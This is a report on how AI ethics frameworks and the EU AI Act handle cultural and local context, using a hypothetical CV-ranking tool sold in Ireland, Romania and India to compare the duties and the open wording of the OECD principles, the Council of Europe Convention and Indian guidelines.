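# How AI ethics frameworks deal with differences of culture and context

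## The frameworks and the terms needed to read them

AI ethics frameworks are documents in which governments, international organisations and standards bodies set out what they expect of AI systems and of the people who make and use them. Most start from a few values stated in general terms, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, which are called principles. "Ethical alignment" is an informal term, with no legal standing, for agreement between a system's behaviour and the values a framework names. Principles are difficult to apply because drafters write them for a continent or the whole world, while an AI system handles particular people's papers in a particular office.

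Suppose a company in Ireland builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. It sells the same software to Romania's public employment service, whose caseworkers use the ranking to decide whom to send to employers, and to a firm in India that is hiring for its own offices. Which rules apply to the tool in each of the three countries, and which of those rules change from one country to another?

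### Principles, laws and standards

Principles come mostly from international organisations and are not legally binding. The best known are the *AI principles* of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. They consist of five values-based principles and five recommendations for policymakers, worded loosely enough to fit almost any country. Legally they are a recommendation, which JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, describes as a political commitment. Governments that sign up should try to carry it out, but no court will make them. Non-members can also adhere, and the OECD (2024) counted eight that had done so by December 2023, including Romania. India was not on that list, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's in June 2019. On paper, then, the hiring tool is subject to much the same principles in all three countries.

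Laws come from legislatures and bind everyone within their scope, and authorities can penalize those who break them. The main law in this report is the EU's AI Act. It is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it, although each state must still name the authorities that will enforce it and set the penalties.

Technical standards come from standards bodies, where experts, many of them employed by companies, agree on how to do things such as run a quality system or document a test. A standard is voluntary until a law or a contract gives it force. The AI Act does this through harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has requested in support of an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, it carries a presumption of conformity, which means that a company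 that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. If the Irish company follows a harmonised standard on data quality, an inspector will start by assuming that its data comply. The company may instead show that it complies in some other way, but this will usually take more work.

### From the first principles to the amended AI Act

The texts built on one another over about seven years. The OECD's governing council adopted its principles on 22 May 2019, according to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the G20 followed within weeks. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and, in May 2023, while it was still under negotiation, asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards the law would need. The OECD revised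 its text in November 2023 and again in 2024. The Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, and its definition of an AI system follows the OECD's revised one almost word for word.

So the law took vocabulary from the principles, and standards bodies were commissioned to write standards for it. The law also depends on those standards, because it leaves its technical content to them and is hard to apply before they exist. The standards came late, and in July 2026 EU lawmakers amended the Act and postponed its rules on high-risk systems. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite the missing standards as one reason.

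### Providers, deployers and intended purpose

Most duties under the AI Act fall on two roles defined in Article 3, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. Here the provider is the Irish company. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. The definition includes public authorities as well as companies, so the Romanian employment service is a deployer. The individual caseworker is not. If the service had commissioned the tool itself and put it into service under its own name, it would also be a provider, with a much longer list of duties.

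The provider also sets the intended purpose, which is the use it specifies for the system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Authorities determine that purpose from the instructions, the technical documentation and even the sales material, so a claim in a brochure can widen it. If the Irish company's documents describe a tool for ranking office workers from CVs in English, a Romanian caseworker who feeds it handwritten forms from warehouse applicants is using it outside its intended purpose. The Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if the company could have foreseen it.

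The definition matters because it is where a law for 27 countries addresses one particular setting. It also lets the seller give the first description of that setting.

### The classes of use

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. A ranking method that faces special requirements in one use could therefore face none when it orders films on a streaming site.

| Class | What follows under the Act | An example from working life |
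|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nobody may market or use a system for this practice | Emotion recognition in the workplace |
| High-risk | Allowed, under strict requirements | Ranking job applicants |
| Transparency duties only | People must learn that they are dealing with AI, or with content it made | A chatbot that answers questions about a vacancy |
| Unregulated | Only a general duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Allocating desks in a shared office |

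The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, and gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The legal basis for that example is Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses. Its fourth point covers recruitment, including systems "to analyse and filter job applications".

That settles the matter for the Irish tool, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives worked examples very close to it. A tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk. So is a tool that an employment agency uses to match jobseekers to vacancies, partly because caseworkers with many applications may rely on it heavily. A system that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, nor is one that arranges the contents of CVs in a database for recruiters to search, because neither has a material effect on who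 gets the job. A program that helps a candidate polish a CV may well affect who gets the job, but it is not high-risk either, because the candidate runs it and the employer has no control over it.

The Irish company probably could not avoid the high-risk class by leaving the final decision to a person. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald reviewed the Commission's draft guidelines on this question, and its *Employment Spotlight* warns employers that human involvement does not by itself change the classification. It counts only as evidence that the system does something narrow or preparatory. In the Commission's own ranking example, recruiters are free to override the list, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. That seems right, since a recruiter with 400 applications and a ranked list will read the top of the list.

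### The same tool in Ireland, Romania and India

In Ireland the company has to meet the Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems. Irish legislation provides for enforcement. The Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of the Irish parliament, describes a new central office, competent authorities, an adjudication system and criminal penalties. The president signed the bill on 21 July 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *First head of Ireland's AI Office appointed*, 2026).

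The same Act applies word for word in Romania, where the employment service will have a deployer's duties. The government has proposed the regulator ANCOM as the main supervisor. ANCOM's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act in Romania* explained in July 2026 that neither ANCOM nor any other authority could check or punish breaches until a national law came into force, and officials were still drafting that law. The officials have some time, since the high-risk duties that concern the hiring tool begin only in December 2027.

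India, by contrast, has no general AI law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, a law firm's guide, dates the country's first binding AI rules to February 2026. They cover only online intermediaries and synthetic content such as deepfakes, so they don't apply to the hiring tool. Ordinary law, such as data protection law, still applies, and India also has a set of national guidelines. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, sets out seven principles called sutras. Under one of them, "Fairness and Equity", developers should avoid discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities. Disregarding the sutra is not itself illegal, though the same conduct may break another law. One of the guidelines' lead authors told DW that India's approach, unlike the EU's, "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures".

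That may not last. In November 2025 the technology ministry saw no need for a separate AI law, but in July 2026 a senior official said the time for one had probably come (Pattanaik, *From Guidelines to Law*, 2026). In October the minister promised a draft paper on regulation within a month (Business Standard, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, 2026). The paper was late by 6 December (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

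The European law can apply to the Indian firm through Article 2 of the AI Act, which covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses their system's output in the Union. The Act therefore applies if the firm uses its tool to fill posts in Bucharest, but not if it ranks applicants in Pune for jobs in Pune. The draft guidelines may widen this scope. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* interprets them to mean that a company abroad may be subject to the Act when it assesses candidates based in the EU.

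The Act defines "placing on the market" as supply on the Union market, so on its plain wording the Irish company would not have a provider's duties for a version sold only in India. Most companies would rather maintain one product than two, so Indian applicants might still get a tool that the company had tested to European requirements. But they would have no European authority to complain to, and the tests might not have included any Indian applications.

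### Context and culture

The Act's text is the same in Dublin and Bucharest, but complying with it takes different work in each city because the applications and the people who read them differ. Writers on AI ethics tend to call all such differences cultural, which blurs the distinction between culture and context.

Context is any feature of the place, people, habits and institutions among which a system will work. For the Romanian service, it includes the language of the applications, the *bacalaureat* certificate that pupils earn at the end of secondary school, and any office rule on how many files a caseworker must open before choosing. Culture is the part of context that concerns what people value and how they interpret a situation. Cultural questions include whether two years at home with a sick parent count against an applicant or in their favour, and whether a modest covering letter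 shows good manners or a lack of drive.

The distinction matters because the problems need different fixes. If the tool marks down Indian applicants because their grades come from a state examination board missing from its training data, it needs a conversion table, which a competent clerk could draw up. Nobody involved disagrees about what the grades are worth, though some people would call this cultural bias. If the company translates its screens into Hindi and announces that it has adapted the product to Indian culture, it has changed only the language, and the penalty for a career gap is still whatever a team in Dublin thought reasonable. To set that penalty properly, the company would have to ask people in India, who may well disagree with one another.

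Much can go wrong with a system even when values are not in dispute. Pattanaik retells the case of a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a computer system in the state of Telangana had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The system dropped thousands of families, and officials left it to them to prove that they were poor. Hardly anyone in India would defend that result as reflecting local values. It was caused by features of the context, namely similar names in the records and officials who accepted the system's output without having to check it. One could argue that deference to a computer is itself a cultural habit, so the line between culture and context is not sharp here. A rule requiring an official to check the file would have helped either way.

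The frameworks use both ideas, sometimes loosely. "Context" appears in the AI Act's definition of intended purpose and repeatedly in the OECD's principles. The Indian committee behind the sutras wants risk assessment specific to the country's context and local datasets for "culturally representative AI models". Local data will help a hiring tool read Indian CVs. But if the data include past hiring decisions, the tool will also learn the preferences of the recruiters who made them, and the fairness sutra exists partly because India wants to get rid of some of those preferences.

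## Reading an international principle for what it fixes and what it leaves open

International principles contain many phrases like "culturally representative", which settle very little until somebody decides which culture is meant and who speaks for it. To work out what a principle requires of the hiring tool, a reader has to find the words that set a requirement, then the words that leave a decision to someone else, and then identify who that is. The OECD's text is a good place to start because it is short and many governments have borrowed from it.

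### The five OECD principles, clause by clause

The table covers the five values-based principles in the wording that the OECD adopted in May 2024.

| Principle | Who has to act | What the wording fixes | Where it passes the decision on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | "Stakeholders" | Aims, such as less inequality, inclusion of underrepresented groups and protection of nature | Nowhere |
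| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | AI actors | A list of values, among them non-discrimination, dignity, privacy, fairness and labour rights, and a duty to have safeguards | Safeguards have to be "consistent with the state of the art" and "appropriate to the context" |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors | People know when they are dealing with AI, and can challenge an output that harms them | The same two phrases; explanations only "where feasible and useful" |
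| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Nobody by name | Systems work safely in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and people can override them or shut them down | "As appropriate", "as needed", "where technically feasible" |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors | Traceable data and decisions, and risk management in every phase of a system's life | The same two phrases; duties "based on their roles, the context"; "as appropriate" |

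The OECD uses "AI actor" for anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including the individuals who operate it. The employment service, the Irish company and the Romanian caseworker are therefore all AI actors, although the caseworker is not a deployer under the AI Act. "Stakeholders" is a wider term that includes everyone a system affects. Read literally, the first principle gives rejected applicants a share of the responsibility for steering AI towards inclusive growth. Nobody could show that an applicant had failed in that responsibility, which may be why the drafters felt no need to soften the wording.

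The safety principle doesn't name who must act. Until 2024 it included duties for AI actors to keep systems traceable and manage risks. The revision moved both duties to the accountability principle because they apply to all the values, and the remaining sentences have "AI systems" and "mechanisms" as their subjects. A general call on AI actors to implement the principles "according to their respective roles" applies to all five, so someone is still responsible for safety. But if the ranking goes wrong and caseworkers can't switch it off, the principle doesn't help decide whether the company should have built an off switch or the service should have insisted on one.

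The named values also differ in how specifically they determine what is acceptable. If the tool marks down applicants who mention that they were union representatives, the relevant value in the second principle is "internationally recognised labour rights", and international conventions on freedom of association already forbid employers to penalise union membership. If the tool marks down a man who spent two years looking after his mother, the nearest value on the list is "fairness". No convention backs that value, so two honest people could both respect the principle and disagree about whether he was treated fairly.

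### Nine conditions in 2019, fourteen in 2024

The five principles contain fourteen conditions, six of them in the accountability principle. "Appropriate to the context" occurs three times and "state of the art" four times, once as "state of art". Two duties depend on "their roles, the context". "As appropriate" occurs twice, and "as needed", "where feasible and useful" and "where technically feasible" occur once each.

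By the same count, the 2019 wording, which the OECD (2024) reprinted in its report on five years of implementation, has nine conditions. The 2024 revision, which was partly meant to make the principles easier to implement, kept all nine and added five.

Most of the additions were attached to new duties, so they did not weaken existing ones. The 2019 principles did not require that people be able to override or retire a harmful system, so a duty to make this possible "as needed" is better than none. The changes to the explanation clause, however, made an existing duty broader but weaker. In 2019, people harmed by a system were to be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 clause covers everyone the system affects and adds the sources of the data, but AI actors have to provide this information only "where feasible and useful". A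 separate clause still requires information that lets people challenge an output, but it no longer specifies what that information should contain.

The revision also changed "bias" to "harmful bias", which the OECD explained as bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. The change is sensible up to a point, because every ranking tool favours some people over others, and a tool for filling accounting jobs should favour qualified accountants. But someone must now decide which preferences are harmful before the duty to deal with them applies.

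The two main phrases leave the decision to different people. In practice, whoever runs the system decides what is "appropriate to the context", at least until a regulator or court disagrees. The company does not control the "state of the art", which changes as techniques improve. An expert could testify that the Irish tool's explanations were worse than those of its competitors, but it would be much harder to find an expert who could testify about what is appropriate in Cluj.

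### Transparency on the hiring tool

Suppose a bookkeeper in Cluj registers with the Romanian employment service. The service's ranking tool places her 212th of 300 for an accounts post, the caseworker sends the employer the top 20, and she hears nothing. Romania adheres to the OECD AI Principles. What does the third principle, on transparency and explainability, require the service to tell her?

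Two things are fixed. She has to know that software took part, and she has to get information with which she can challenge the result. The service could try to meet the principle in at least three ways:

- It could put a notice on its website that it uses AI to rank applicants.
- It could publish the factors the tool considers, such as qualifications, years of experience and recent employment.
- It could tell her that the tool placed her low mainly because it found no accounting certificate in her file.

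The notice makes her aware of the tool but gives her nothing to challenge, so the wording rules out giving the notice alone. The list of factors lets her guess at the reason. The individual reason lets her act, because she does hold a certificate but had uploaded it as a photograph that the tool could not read. The wording does not settle which of these two she should get.

So the service has to look at the context. The bookkeeper is dealing with a public authority and has no other employment service to turn to, and a caseworker who already has her file could correct it in a few minutes. These facts favour giving her individual reasons. The Indian firm, whose government has endorsed similar principles through the G20, might receive 9,000 applications for 40 posts in Pune and have no staff assigned to individual applications. It could argue that a published list of factors, with individual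 reasons on request, is appropriate there. That reading would be defensible, but Indian applicants would get less explanation than the bookkeeper.

The phrase "state of the art" becomes relevant when the service asks whether the tool can produce a reliable reason for an individual result. If the tool adds up weighted scores, the reason can come directly from the weights. If a large language model does the ranking, the explanation it writes may not match what determined the score. The company could then argue that it has to explain less because of the technique it chose. A stricter reading compares the tool with the best that hiring software can do. This fits the wording better, since "the art" refers to the whole field rather than one company's technique.

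The company knows how the score works, and the service knows the applicant and how to reach her. Both are AI actors, and the principle does not divide the work between them, so they have to do that in their contract. The contract might require that, within ten days, every applicant whom the service does not send forward receives, in Romanian or Hungarian, the three reasons that most lowered the ranking and the name of an official who can correct the file. An auditor could check compliance by pulling fifty files. None of these details is in the principle, and they would have to come from people who had thought about Cluj.

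### What counts as an acceptable system

The main frameworks all define an ethically acceptable AI system as one that agrees with an existing body of norms, but they differ in which norms they choose.

The OECD refers to the rule of law, human rights, and "democratic and human-centred values". UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, also starts from human rights and dignity but places diversity and the flourishing of the environment alongside them as values in their own right. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) has the narrowest base. It is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Article 1 requires activities within an AI system's lifecycle to be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".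 The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

These choices can change the verdict on the same tool. Suppose the Irish software works best on CVs in the terse international style and ranks applicants lower when they follow a local custom, such as opening with a paragraph about family and home town. If the custom belongs mainly to one ethnic group, this may be indirect discrimination, which all three frameworks cover. If people of every group in the region write that way, nobody's right to equal treatment is obviously at stake. A critic could still appeal to UNESCO's framework, because a tool that leads a whole region to abandon its own way of writing reduces cultural diversity. The OECD lists "diversity" without specifying what kind. Under the Convention, the critic would have to identify a human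 right that the tool affects.

The advantage of the narrower base is that human rights are backed by treaties, courts and decades of judgments. Article 4 of the Convention refers to obligations "as enshrined in applicable international law and in its domestic law", and a lawyer can look up those obligations. Cultural diversity and human-centred values have far less case law, so a framework that relies on them covers more issues but leaves more of them open to interpretation.

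The Convention is also worded differently. Its articles begin "Each Party shall", while the OECD principles say what AI actors "should" do. The Convention's duties fall on states, which must then set requirements for companies and have wide discretion in doing so. States implement its principles "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system", and their transparency and oversight rules must be "tailored to the specific contexts and risks". Governments therefore judge what the context requires before any obligation reaches a company.

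### The choice over private companies

The Convention leaves states the most freedom over the private sector. Each state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private bodies acting for them, which would cover the Romanian employment service. For other private activity, such as a firm using the tool to fill its own vacancies, Article 3 lets a state either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks.

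The choice has limits. The measures must conform with the treaty's object and purpose, and in taking them a state "may not derogate from or limit the application of its international obligations" on human rights. Each state must also declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, though it may change that choice later.

By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed three declarations that differ in practice. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not describe in its declaration. The EU will also apply the principles and obligations, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act. For a private employer in Dublin or Bucharest, the treaty's transparency provisions will therefore require roughly what the Act and other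 EU law already require. The Indian firm falls outside the treaty because India has not signed it.

The Convention is not yet in force. By October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed it, among them the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to the legal journal eucrim. The EU is not a member, so at the end of October the treaty still needed three more ratifications, including at least two from members. Eunews reported a further three-month wait after the fifth ratification, so the treaty could enter into force in March 2027 at the earliest.

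### Regional texts that promise flexibility

Regional organisations tend to emphasise the freedom they leave to governments. The 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics from ASEAN, Southeast Asia's regional body, is voluntary and leaves each member to decide whether to legislate. The African Union's continental AI strategy, from the same year, relies on member states to write their own strategies and laws.

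The Digital Cooperation Organization, a Riyadh-based body of governments from the Middle East, Africa, South Asia and Europe, goes further in its *DCO Principles for Ethical AI* (2025). It promises its members consistent ethical standards "while allowing flexibility for localized implementation" and acknowledges, as the OECD does not, that the interpretation of principles "can vary across cultural, religious, and historical contexts".

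The limit on this flexibility is a "strong emphasis on human rights protection". This is much weaker than the Convention's rule against derogation, because emphasis is a matter of degree and the document contains no procedure for deciding when a local interpretation has gone too far.

The fairness principle shows why one might need such a procedure. It says AI outcomes should be consistent across demographic groups "while respecting cultural diversity, regional differences, and local values". These aims are often compatible, but imagine a town where most employers think that mothers of small children should not work nights. A hiring tool that respects this local value will rank mothers lower for night shifts, so its outcomes will differ by sex. This ranking conflicts with the organisation's non-discrimination principle, which lists gender as a protected attribute. A reader who takes the document's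 emphasis on human rights seriously will side with the mothers, and that is surely the better reading, but a government that preferred the employers' view could still quote the document in support.

The same list includes nationality. Saudi Arabia, a member, requires private firms to employ minimum shares of Saudi nationals, so a hiring tool there would presumably have to take nationality into account. The principle forbids only "unjust impacts" based on nationality, and the Saudi government can argue that its quotas are just. The fairness principle does not settle whether they are, which is a serious question about labour markets that depend on migrants.

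### What governments did with the freedom

By January 2024 the 46 countries adhering to the OECD principles had reported about 850 AI policy initiatives, and 41 of the countries had a national AI strategy. The OECD reached the same verdict, "Evidence indicates progress", on each of its five principles and five recommendations to governments, so the verdict is not very informative. The evidence consists largely of governments' reports on their own policies, which show government activity but not how many AI systems changed as a result.

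On human rights and fairness, governments had issued "primarily non-binding guidelines or initiatives". But the OECD reports that Dutch public authorities must assess the effect of their algorithms on fundamental rights, and that some countries were introducing audit requirements for hiring tools.

Transparency is the clearest example of what the open wording allowed. Helsinki and Amsterdam published registers of the algorithms they use. Ontario made employers tell staff about electronic monitoring. In France, Germany and Italy, the law requires employers to get the agreement of worker representatives before they use digital technology to monitor staff. Norwegian law requires public bodies to explain decisions about particular people. All of these count as transparency, but they inform different people at different times. A journalist could use a register like Helsinki's to find out that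 the employment service uses a ranking tool. The Norwegian rule would be more useful to the bookkeeper in Cluj, because it requires an explanation of the individual decision.

Some governments told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning the principles into "practical, actionable measures", because the principles are so high-level and wide-ranging. Several wanted technical standards and certification. The OECD does not report how many governments raised this difficulty, and participation in its questionnaire was uneven, with seventeen governments answering one question about advanced AI and only seven answering another.

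The OECD's count prominently included Canada's proposed AI law and the 2023 US executive order on AI. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued, and President Trump revoked the order the same month. Both countries still adhere to the principles, and neither the lapse nor the revocation broke them.

UNESCO follows up its Recommendation with readiness assessments, in which a country examines its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. Chile was among the first to complete one, and in 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to congress, which is a more concrete result than a guideline. But these assessments measure whether a country is equipped to apply the principles, and a well-equipped country may still have a public employment service that ranks people badly.

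### One charter in fifty business units

Governments have political reasons to read a text in their own way, so a case within a single company is a useful comparison. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) studies a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. Its head office had issued an AI charter that formally applied to every unit, with principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy. The research team, which included staff of the luxury group LVMH, interviewed employees and read documents over about a year from June 2024.

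The units had applied the same charter very differently. Some measured fairness when evaluating models, while others measured only performance. Practice also varied by region. Rules and expectations about consent differed between jurisdictions, teams adjusted systems to local norms inconsistently, and only some tested how a system treated different demographic groups. Employees had software for measuring fairness but often did not know which measure mattered for their system, and nobody at the centre could tell them.

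The study covered one company, and the researchers did not have direct access to its code or data. Many of the systems they looked at recommended products or forecast sales, where mistakes do less harm than in hiring. Head office was also still working out how to check compliance, so weak enforcement may explain as much of the divergence as loose wording does. Still, the case makes it hard to blame divergence only on governments that sign in bad faith. The company's units had no sovereignty to defend, but they understood the charter differently because it left interpretation to them.

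Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend a short list of minimum practices for every unit, such as documenting each model and recording where its data came from, with anything beyond the minimum decided locally. This seems right, and it is roughly what the OECD principles lack, since they leave a good deal to local choice and set very few minimum requirements.

### The dispute over loose wording

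Critics complain that anyone can sign such texts without having to comply. Their best example is the G20's version of the principles, which includes the phrase "democratic values" and had China, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the governments that endorsed it. Governments with such different ideas of democracy could all accept the phrase because it did not require any of them to change anything. The conditions make this worse, since a company with weak safeguards can always say they were appropriate to the context.

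Defenders answer that agreement on words has to come first, because governments with a common vocabulary can negotiate details later but may never agree on anything if they insist on the details at the start. The Council of Europe planned for later additions in the preamble to its treaty, which recognises the "framework character" of the text, "which may be supplemented by further instruments". The OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and a 2019 text that specified methods of explanation would have aged badly once chatbots arrived.

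The defenders' strongest evidence is the definition of an AI system. Like the AI Act, the Convention took it from the OECD, changing little more than a "can" to a "may". Officials in Dublin, Tokyo and Washington can now at least argue about the same class of machines. But the definition is one of the most exact sentences in the OECD's text, so its success also supports exact wording. The term "fairness" was adopted just as widely, but its meaning is still as vague as it was in the OECD's text.

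Where the values became more exact, a legislature made them so. The OECD describes countries as "codifying" its principles into binding law, with the EU's AI Act as a leading example, and the Act does turn general concern about hiring software into duties for named parties. Nobody can say whether the EU would have legislated without the principles, but they probably made it easier for other countries to recognise what it was doing.

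India is a harder case for defenders of the principle's shared wording. Its government endorsed that wording more than seven years ago but has not yet turned it into a binding rule for hiring tools. The wording may still help if India legislates, but so far it has brought job applicants in Pune no closer to an exact requirement.

The critics overstate their case too. Even at its loosest, the transparency principle rules out a bare notice on a website, so a company can fail to meet it. But failing has no consequences until someone with power over the company writes the ten days and the three reasons into a rule. For the Romanian service, that could be the EU, the Romanian government or the service's own management, while in Pune, for now, it is the hiring firm.

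## Finding how much room the EU AI Act leaves to countries and companies

Romania's parliament could try to write the ten days and the three reasons into national law. If that law required the Irish company to build its tool differently, a court would almost certainly set it aside, because EU countries gave up most of their power to regulate the makers of AI systems when they agreed to the AI Act. The law would have a much better chance of surviving if it governed how the employment service treats jobseekers.

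### The aims in the Act

Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most governments have responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations. The EU chose binding rules instead. Article 1, reproduced in springlex's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), gives their purpose. The Act is meant to improve the internal market, in which goods and services cross EU borders freely, and to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. It also has to give strong protection to people's health and safety and to their rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those rights include non-discrimination and data protection, but also the freedom to conduct a business.

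The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines 68 terms in Article 3, but "human-centric" and "trustworthy" are not among them. Recital 6 comes closest to defining them, with the statement that AI should "serve as a tool for people". Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Judges use them to interpret the articles, but they impose no duties themselves. A regulator can therefore fine the Irish company only for breaching a specific duty, such as the one on data quality, and not because its tool is insufficiently human-centric.

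Recital 27 of the Act summarises the seven principles in the ethics guidelines that an expert group appointed by the Commission wrote in 2019. Under "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" it mentions promoting "cultural diversity", but this is not a requirement. The recital calls the principles non-binding, says developers should apply them "when possible", and otherwise offers them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The biases it warns against are those that EU or national law already prohibits. A critic who objects that the hiring tool makes a whole region give up its own way of writing a CV could cite recital 27, but would still need an article of the Act to base a complaint on.

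Recital 110 uses the word "alignment" in another sense, to mean whether a model does what people intend. It lists "alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models, alongside help with weapons and models that copy themselves. A hiring tool could be aligned in this sense and still be unfair, if its makers intended it to penalize career gaps.

### Full and minimum harmonisation

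The EU harmonises national laws, which means replacing them with a common rule, in two ways. Under minimum harmonisation, countries may go beyond the common rule. For example, EU law gives every worker at least four weeks of paid holiday, and a country may give six. Under full harmonisation, countries may require neither more nor less than the common rule. This suits products, because a manufacturer that has met one set of rules can sell the same product in all 27 countries.

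The AI Act mostly follows the product model. Its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. According to recital 1, the Act prevents countries from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". The reason, according to recital 3, is that some countries were already considering their own AI rules, which lawmakers feared would fragment the market.

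The Act does leave countries some powers:

| Subject | What a country may do | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Design, data and testing of high-risk systems | Add nothing to the Act's requirements | Articles 8 to 15, read with recital 1 |
| Employers' use of AI | Adopt rules that are more favourable to workers | Article 2(11) |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Leave it banned, allow it within the Act's limits, or restrict it further | Article 5(5) |
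| Facial recognition on recorded footage | Restrict it further | Article 26(10) |
| General laws that also affect AI, such as labour law | Keep them, if they pursue other legitimate aims | Recital 9 |

Countries have the clearest choice over live facial recognition, which the Act calls "real-time remote biometric identification". Police may use it in public places only if their country passes a law allowing it. That law can cover at most three purposes: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing a serious and specific threat such as a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Countries can set stricter rules but not laxer ones. The outer limit varies slightly between countries, because a listed crime counts only if the country's own law sets a maximum sentence of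 at least four years in prison for it.

The workers' exception matters more for hiring. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows that lawmakers left it unchanged in 2026. Ireland could use it to make employers consult their staff before buying a ranking tool, and a trade union could negotiate stricter terms in a collective agreement. Whether job applicants benefit is less clear, because the exception covers workers' rights regarding AI used "by employers" and the Act doesn't define a worker. EU law treats jobseekers as workers for some purposes, so a court might include people who apply directly to a firm. The bookkeeper in Cluj is in a weaker position because the employment service that ranks her won't employ her.

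Recital 9 may help her more. It preserves national laws that limit the use of AI, such as labour law and laws protecting minors, as long as they pursue other legitimate aims and are not specific to AI. Suppose Romania required the employment service to tell every jobseeker within ten days why it had not put them forward, whether a caseworker or a program had drawn up the list. That rule would probably stand because it concerns fair administration. The same rule limited to AI rankings would be easier to attack, so a parliament worried about AI may do better to write a general law that doesn't mention it.

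### Gill-Pedro's case for deeper rights assessments

The hardest case is Article 27, which requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The Commission's proposal did not include this duty. Parliament wanted it for every deployer of a high-risk system, national governments objected, and the compromise covers mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services. It therefore applies to the Romanian employment service but not to an ordinary private employer. The article does not specify whether a country may require more.

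Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that it may. His argument has four steps:

1. The Act fully harmonises the duties of providers, so countries can't ask more of the companies that make AI systems.
2. Nothing in the Act obliges a public body to use an AI system.
3. A public body that decides not to use one does not obstruct trade between EU countries, so its decision falls outside EU law.
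4. A body that is free to refuse a system is also free to examine it as thoroughly as it likes first. Article 27 is therefore only a minimum, and countries and their authorities may go beyond it.

The claim about trade relies on a comparison with the free movement of goods. In 1974 the EU's Court of Justice held that any national rule capable of hindering trade, even indirectly or potentially, was in principle forbidden. Almost any rule can do that, and traders used the judgment to challenge many kinds of national laws. The Court narrowed this rule in 1993 in *Keck and Mithouard*, a case about a French ban on reselling goods at a loss. Rules about the product itself, such as its ingredients or packaging, remained suspect because a foreign manufacturer might have to change the product to comply. Rules about "selling arrangements", such as shop opening hours, were acceptable even if they reduced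 sales, as long as they applied to all traders and affected imports no more than domestic goods.

Gill-Pedro treats a public body's refusal as equivalent to a selling arrangement. If the Romanian service turns down the Irish tool, the company loses a customer but does not have to redesign anything, and a Romanian competitor could lose the same customer in the same way. He writes that a university that wants to serve more vegetarian dishes need not consult Swedish meat producers, even though they have an interest in people eating meat. He also thinks the company could not invoke its Charter freedom to conduct a business, because the Charter binds countries only when they act within the scope of EU law.

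He applies the same reasoning to assessments that the Act doesn't require. A local council might want to assess a spam filter, though Article 27 doesn't require it to, because the filter could discard an email from a suicidal resident. It would be odd if a law meant to protect fundamental rights stopped the council from checking.

### Objections to the four steps

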